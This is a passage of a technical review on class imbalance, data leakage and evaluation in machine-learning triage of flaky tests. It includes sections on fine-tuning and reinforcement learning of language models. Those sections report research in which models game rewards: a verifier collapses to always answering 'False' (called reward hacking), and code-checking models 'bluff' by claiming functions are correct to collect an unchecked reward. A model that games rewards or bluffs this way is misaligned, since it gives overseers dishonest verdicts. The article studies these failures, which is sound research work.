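Test data can also leak into training through synthetic examples. FlakyCat includes two altered copies of each original test, with different variable names, text and unused declarations. The FlakyCat paper describes the method as an adaptation of SMOTE, although it edits one test at a time instead of blending two. If a random split puts an original in the training set and its copy in the test set, the model is evaluated partly on code it has already seen.

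In *Assessing Data Augmentation-Induced Bias in Training and Testing of Machine Learning Models*, More and Bradbury (2025) measured the effect by training a model on 295 original tests, then trying it on 74 new originals and on 717 altered copies of the training tests.

| Cause of flakiness | F1, new originals | F1, altered copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asynchronous wait | 61% | 69% |
| Unordered collections | 75% | 88% |
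| Concurrency | 40% | 52% |
| Time | 57% | 69% |
| Test order | 86% | 81% |
| Average | 64% | 72% |

The average gap of eight points is a rough estimate, because three of the categories have fewer than ten new tests each. More and Bradbury suggest that artefacts of the alteration process made the copies easier to classify. But this model had trained only on originals, so it could not have learned those artefacts. A more likely reason is that the copies resembled the originals it had trained on.

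They also found that adding altered copies to the training data raised average F1 from 48% to 60%. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the training copies, because they added copies to the test set at the same time. Their advice to test only on originals is sound regardless of the size of the effect.

### Splitting by project or by time

Whether to keep training and test projects separate depends on where the model will be used. A vendor selling a triage tool to new customers needs to know how well it works on projects it has never seen. Afeltra and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Investigation into Cross-Project Flaky Test Prediction*, note that most earlier research had trained and tested within a single project or dataset, which can't show how well a model works on new projects.

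A company that trains a model on its own failures can reasonably let the model use clues specific to its own code, such as the name of an unreliable server. A split by project is therefore too strict for that company, but a random split is too easy because it can put failures from the same bug in both the training set and the test set.

The usual solution is to train on earlier failures and test on later ones, as the company would in practice. Haben's MCC on Chromium was much lower with this kind of split, and Gültekin and colleagues cite an earlier replication in which performance on newer versions of the same projects fell by up to 21%.

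A split by date still needs some care:

- A bug that began before the cut can keep causing failures after it. To measure how well the model handles new bugs, the team should leave those failures out of the test.
- Every feature has to use only information available when the test failed. A test's flake rate over the whole year would reveal what happened later.
- Recent labels may be incomplete. If users take a month to report a missed defect, failures from the past month will contain defects that nobody has recorded yet.
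- Base rates can change within the test period, so monthly results are more informative than one average.

A company may need both kinds of split if it wants to use the model on existing projects and new ones.

### A test checklist

1. Split the data before resampling or creating synthetic examples. Test only on real failures, and keep failures from the same bug on one side of the split.
2. Test on later failures for use in the same projects, and on unseen projects for use elsewhere.
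3. Start each fold with a fresh model, and choose the threshold without using the test data.
4. Use the same labelling procedure for both classes where possible, and report how many reruns it involved.
5. Test at the real rates. If that would need too many labels, measure recall and the false-alarm rate separately and calculate the precision.
6. Publish the number of right and wrong answers for each class so that other teams can convert the results to their own base rates.
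7. Give precision and recall for the rare class, with margins of error based on the number of separate bugs.
8. Compare the model with every constant answer and with a simple rule, such as one based on word counts. In Chromium, a precision of 99.2% for flaky failures was barely better than always answering "flaky".
9. Change details that shouldn't matter, such as variable names or machine names, and check whether the answers change. Changes of this kind lowered FlakyLens's macro F1 by up to 18.4 points.
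10. Calculate the cost of the model's decisions at the threshold the team will use, and compare it with the cost of treating every failure the same way.

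## Class mix in the training of language models

A team can also build a triage classifier by fine-tuning a language model, which means taking a model already trained on a huge amount of text and continuing its training on a much smaller set of labelled examples. If the model learns to answer each log with the name of a class, it is trained with the same loss as an ordinary classifier, so the class mix in the labelled examples shifts its scores in the same way. But a language model may recognise some rare classes before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can make it worse at recognising them.

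### Balanced and natural mixes in fine-tuning

Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, fine-tuned models from OpenAI and Mistral to classify the release notes of app updates by how innovative the changes were, and product reviews by how original the customers' suggestions were. They used training sets of 100 to 2,000 examples, with the classes either at their real rates or in equal shares. The balanced sets gave higher peak macro F1 scores in both tasks. On the app updates, balancing also made small training sets less risky. Mistral Small needed 1,000 balanced examples to beat its untuned version, but 2,000 at the real rates. GPT-4.1 did worse than its untuned version after training on 500 examples at the real rates.

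These results favour balancing, but macro F1 counts every class equally, so it rewards any change that makes a model predict the small classes more often. A fine-tuned model normally answers with the most likely class name, which has the same effect as a fixed threshold. Correcting the probabilities of the class names might therefore have produced some of the gain without changing the training data.

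Balancing had mixed effects in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (Krishna, Naik and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on a set of product reviews from the online shop Flipkart in which about 20% were negative. They fine-tuned a second copy on a balanced version of the set, in which half were negative, then tested both copies on other data. The table shows their accuracy.

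| Test data | No fine-tuning | Natural mix | Half negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pile (toxic text) | 38.45% | 39.10% | 50.05% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 31.80% | 38.70% | 38.80% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 51.45% | 77.15% | 57.80% |

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the natural mix helped on IMDb because the class rates there were similar. But the standard IMDb collection has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the balanced mix was closer. Their other explanation is more convincing. Flipkart's negative reviews are longer than its positive ones, so a model can learn to associate length with "negative". Adding negative reviews may have strengthened this shortcut, which doesn't work on IMDb. The balanced model did label too many film reviews negative, which fits this explanation.

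The size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one model for each mix. The comparison also doesn't report how the balanced model performed on Flipkart's own reviews, which a team training on its own failures would most want to know.

### Rare classes the model already knew

Fine-tuning on lopsided data can leave a model worse at rare classes than it was before. Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, using vision-language models, which take a picture and a written prompt and answer in words. They chose 20 classes from each of six picture collections and made ten of each 20 rare. In Food-101, for example, each common dish had 750 training pictures and each rare dish had five. On the collections with many similar-looking classes, accuracy on the common classes reached nearly 100%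 within one pass through the data, while accuracy on the rare classes fell below its starting level and stayed there. The damage was greatest when the imbalance was severe and the rare classes looked like common ones.

The remedy was to change the prompt after training. The researchers had fine-tuned the models with prompts that described the classes, for example by giving the features that distinguish one dish from another. Changing these descriptions at test time raised recall on the rare classes and also helped models trained on oversampled data. The table gives rare-class recall for five of the collections, with the results for other prompts averaged.

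| Pictures | Training prompt | Other prompts | Oversampled, training prompt | Oversampled, other prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food-101 | 65.7% | 71.7% | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Aircraft | 35.5% | 41.0% | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| Dogs | 57.0% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet | 45.3% | 47.9% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
| PlantNet | 9.8% | 13.6% | 19.2% | 28.7% |

On the sixth collection, which contains birds, changing the prompt raised recall from 40.8% to 46.3%, while oversampling alone raised it to 57.4%. Recall on the common classes usually fell, by 0.2 points for food and 6.6 points for birds. Averaging the scores from several prompts reduced the loss for birds to 3.7 points and kept the gain on rare classes.

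To find out why this worked, Ben Baruch and colleagues split each layer's computation into the part the original model would have done and the part fine-tuning had added. When they removed the added part and kept the training prompt, rare-class recall on Food-101 rose by about 21 points, to 89.2%. On the aircraft images, it more than doubled, from 34.3% to 77.7%. The model had therefore retained much of its ability to recognize the rare classes, and fine-tuning had mostly stopped it from giving those answers. Using a different prompt also no longer helped, which suggests that a new prompt works by weakening the effect of fine-tuning.

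The remedy helps only in limited cases. Switching between prompts that only listed the class names didn't help, and a new prompt can do harm if fine-tuning hasn't suppressed the rare classes. The original model may also have learned nothing about a company's own error codes, so there would be no earlier knowledge to recover. Still, a triage team can easily measure the untuned model's recall on defects first. If recall is lower after fine-tuning, the training mix is a likely cause.

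### Rewards and the constant answer

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. The reward can come from a program that checks the answer. A popular method called GRPO has the model answer the same prompt several times and subtracts the average reward of those answers from each one's reward. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, they have no effect on training.

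In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used this kind of training to build a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution to a maths problem is right. The verifier wrote a critique ending in "True" or "False" and earned a reward if that verdict was correct. About 75% of the solutions in one training set were wrong, and the model quickly moved towards answering "False" every time. It had become a constant predictor, which earns the reward about 75% of the time on that set, though the researchers call this reward hacking.

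Imbalance has a stronger effect here than in ordinary training. Suppose the model can't yet tell right solutions from wrong ones and answers "False" with probability h for all of them. If a share q of the solutions are wrong, the average push towards "False" is proportional to

$$h(1-h)\,\bigl(q-(1-q)\bigr)$$

With q = 0.75, this is positive for every h between 0 and 1, so h keeps rising. In ordinary training the push is proportional to q − h, so h settles at 0.75. The same data would therefore train one model to estimate that three-quarters of solutions are wrong and the other to call them all wrong. The constant answer is also hard to escape, because once the model answers "False" 99% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 answers contain a "True", and the other groups provide no training signal.

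Yang and colleagues fixed the problem by sampling equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. That makes the expression zero, so the model can raise its reward only by distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones. They also restricted the training data to problems on which fewer than 60% of the solutions were right, to focus training on correct answers that most attempts had missed. They then used the finished verifier to help choose among 16 solutions to each problem. Overall accuracy was 58.2% with a small solver and 63.0% with a larger one, compared with 55.7% and 61.8% for a majority vote. The evidence that imbalance caused the collapse is a single set of training curves, but the arithmetic makes that explanation plausible.

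It's less clear that the natural rates caused the problem. The two solvers' solutions were right 49.2% and 57.3% of the time on the benchmarks, so the balanced mix was closer than the lopsided one to the rates the verifier would encounter. The researchers had removed solutions with duplicate answers from the training data. This probably contributed to the imbalance, because correct solutions to a problem all have the same answer.

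### Paying for one verdict without checking it

Rewards are harder to design when a program can check only one of the verdicts. A failing test can prove that code has a bug, but passing tests can't prove that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied what happens when training rewards the verdict "correct" without checking it.

The researchers used short Python functions, half of them correct and half with a planted bug. The model answered either "correct" or "buggy", and with "buggy" it gave a counterexample, meaning an input on which the function fails. A valid counterexample earned a reward of r, an invalid one earned nothing, and "correct" always earned b, set at 0.3. The researchers could have tested for the planted bugs, but they left out that check so that each buggy function would represent one whose bug the tests miss. They call it a bluff when the model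 answers "correct" for such a function.

If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, reporting a bug in a buggy function earns pr on average and bluffing earns b. Reporting therefore pays better when pr/b is above 1. But the training batch also contains correct functions. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes "buggy" more likely on buggy functions only when

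$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1+\kappa$$

where the extra term is

$$\kappa = \frac{c}{b} \times \frac{W_o}{W_t} \times s$$

The terms are as follows:

- **p̃** is the success rate of the model's counterexamples, averaged over the buggy functions. Functions on which the model gives both verdicts count most, because a group of identical verdicts doesn't change how often the model gives each one.
- **r/b** is the payment for a valid counterexample divided by the payment for "correct".
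- **1** is the break-even point on buggy functions alone, where reporting a bug and bluffing earn the same on average.
- **κ** (kappa) is the extra margin needed to overcome the effect of the correct functions.
- **W_o and W_t** measure how undecided the model is about correct and buggy functions. Each function adds h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model calls it buggy. A function adds 0.25 if the verdict is a coin toss and nothing if the verdict is always the same.
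- **c** is how much more "correct" earns than "buggy" on a correct function. In this experiment c equals b, so the two cancel out.
- **s** measures how far training on correct functions changes the verdict on buggy ones, relative to training on other buggy functions. It would be 0 if there were no carry-over and 1 if the effects were equal.

A correct function has no valid counterexample, so the verdict "buggy" gets no reward there and "correct" gets a reward of b. Training rightly makes "correct" more likely on those functions, but the same parameters produce the verdict for every function, so "correct" also becomes more likely on buggy ones. In the two models tested, a 3-billion-parameter coding model and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, s was close to 1. Their verdicts were also about equally uncertain on the two kinds of function, so 1 + κ started at 1.9 to 2.0.

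Suppose r is 0.51, which makes pr/b 1.25 for the coding model. Its weighted success rate p̃ was 0.67, so reporting a bug earned 0.34 on average, only 0.04 more than bluffing. The correct functions pushed the model towards "correct" about seven times as strongly as the buggy ones pushed it towards "buggy". As the condition predicts, the share of buggy functions that the model called buggy fell from 66% to zero within 30 steps.

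It then climbed back to 39% by step 100 because the model had become nearly certain about the correct functions. That certainty had shrunk W_o and κ, so the small advantage of reporting bugs began to matter. Recovery is possible only if the model still reports a bug occasionally. With pr/b at 0.95, the model stopped reporting bugs and didn't resume.

### Separating the mix from the payments

In this experiment, the left side of the condition depends on the rewards and the model's skill, while the right side depends on the class mix and how uncertain the model is about each class. The coding model's runs show the effect of changing each side.

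| Functions in training | pr/b | Buggy functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 66% | 80% |
| Half buggy | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| Half buggy | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| Half buggy | 2 | 74% | 79% |
| Half buggy | 3 | 93% | 45% |
| All buggy | 1.25 | 100% | 0% |

The results are from step 100, except for the all-buggy run, which ended at step 30. Comparing the two runs at 1.25 shows the effect of the mix. With no correct functions in training, κ was zero and the early fall disappeared, but the model soon called every function buggy, an answer that nothing in its training set penalised.

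The four runs in which half the functions were buggy show the effect of the rewards. At a reward ratio of 2, the model found more bugs than before and was almost as accurate on correct functions. At 3, it labeled more than half of the correct functions buggy, and Phi labeled 48% of them buggy. Carry-over occurs in this direction too, since a large reward for finding bugs makes the answer "buggy" more likely on all functions, even though that answer earns no reward on correct ones.

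Based on the measured couplings, this overshoot should begin at a pr/b of about 2.15 to 2.2, and bug reports should rise from the start when pr/b is above about 2.1. Both points depend on W_o/W_t, so changing the mix would move them together. In the short run, then, mix and payments mostly control how readily the model gives each verdict, rather than how well it tells the two kinds of function apart. This is roughly what Elkan's equivalence between class mix and costs would suggest.

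If the couplings were the same in triage, a natural mix of 99 other failures for each defect would give a κ of around 94, assuming the model was equally undecided about both. For defect reports to rise from the start, their average reward would have to be about 95 times that of the unchecked answer. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that a rare class can disappear from a model's answers early in reinforcement learning, even when the rewards seem to favour it.

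Bottman and Oblomkov also found that checking the answers had an effect of its own. They used logic puzzles in which the model had to say whether a statement follows from given rules. Bluffing meant claiming that it follows when it doesn't, and an honest answer had to include a proof. In one set of runs, a program rewarded only valid proofs. In another, a lottery rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. With pr/b at 0.95, all four models trained with the checker recovered from an early fall and ended up giving the honest answer on 68% to 85% of the puzzles, while all four lottery models collapsed. The checker had raised the share of valid proofs from 77% to at least 86%, enough for honest answers to earn more reward than bluffing.

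A collapsed model may still contain information that its answers don't reflect. In ten models that had collapsed on the puzzles, a linear classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning still separated the two kinds of puzzle afterward, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores for most puzzles where the statement doesn't follow had moved past the old cutoff, so the classifier now labeled them as puzzles where it does. This is much like a classifier that ranks cases well but has a badly placed threshold.

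The code results need repeating, since each setting had only one run per model. The theory assumes that the verdict comes at the start of the answer, as it did in these models. Models that reason at length before giving a verdict may behave differently.

### What 71 diagnoses can show about rare causes

Many triage tools avoid choosing a training mix by prompting a general model. One of them, Google's Auto-Diagnose, succeeded on 90.14% of 71 failures. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 95%. The figure also combines all causes of failure, so a tool that failed on every defect could still score 90% if defects made up only a few percent of failures.

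A sample of 71 also contains few examples of any rare cause. If a cause is responsible for 1% of failures, there is a 49% chance that the sample would include no examples of it. A cause responsible for 5% would appear about four times. Even if the tool got all four right, its true success rate on that cause could plausibly be as low as 47%.

Ziftci and colleagues traced all seven misses to missing logs. In four cases the program running the test had crashed without saving its logs, and in the other three a component of the software under test had done so. This suggests the model can usually find the cause when the logs are available. But if some product defects cause crashes, the misses may be concentrated among product defects, the class that matters most. The standard for success was also fairly lenient, since experts accepted a diagnosis if either its conclusion or any log line it highlighted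 gave accurate context for the root cause.

Network faults should be rarer in this sample than in many other systems, because Auto-Diagnose handles tests that run in isolation from outside services. User ratings are too sparse to fill the gaps. The tool ran 224,782 times, but authors marked a diagnosis as helpful or unhelpful only 81 times, and 51 of those ratings were positive. A more useful test would collect confirmed failures from each cause, report a success rate for each, and use a random sample to estimate how common the causes are.

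### Prompting a model to spot flaky tests

*Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* shows that the wording of a prompt can change how often a model chooses a class without making it much better at recognising that class. The researchers tried three prompts. The plain one only asked whether a test was flaky, the second added instructions to look for problems in the code, and the third also included three flaky and three non-flaky examples. The table gives results from the first of three runs on the IDoFT data, where 85% of the tests were flaky.

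| Model | Prompt | Flaky tests called flaky | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 14% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | Instructions | 78% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | Instructions and examples | 83% | 0.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Plain | 29% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Instructions | 58% | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Instructions and examples | 75% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480b | Plain | 26% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480b | Instructions | 94% | 0.05 |
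| Qwen3-Coder-480b | Instructions and examples | 49% | 0.11 |

Asking GPT-4o to look for problems made it find far more of the flaky tests, but its MCC fell to zero because it called non-flaky tests flaky as often as it did flaky ones. With the same instructions, Qwen's F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.89, but always answering "flaky" would have scored 0.92, and Qwen's MCC fell. The examples helped GPT-OSS more than a change of threshold could explain, but its MCC was still low, at 0.27.

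On FlakeBench, where about 3% of tests are flaky, GPT-OSS with the plain prompt had the best MCC, 0.17. It found 53% of the flaky tests with a precision of 10%. Even at the setting that should make outputs most repeatable, GPT-4o with the added instructions changed its answer on up to 25% of the tests between runs.

Two of the researchers looked at 50 flaky tests and judged that a skilled developer would spot some kinds from the test alone, such as a test that relies on the order of an unordered collection. Other kinds depended on side effects in code outside the test.

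Google's newer repair agent, FlowAgent, can search that code and run tests, but a filter excludes tests already known to be flaky. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports that FlowAgent produced a correct fix for 131 of 195 randomly chosen failures. Because of the filter, this result doesn't show whether the agent can tell a flaky failure from a genuine one. The filter also has a drawback if flaky tests catch real defects as often as they did in Chromium, because FlowAgent wouldn't help with a genuine failure in a test already on the flaky list.
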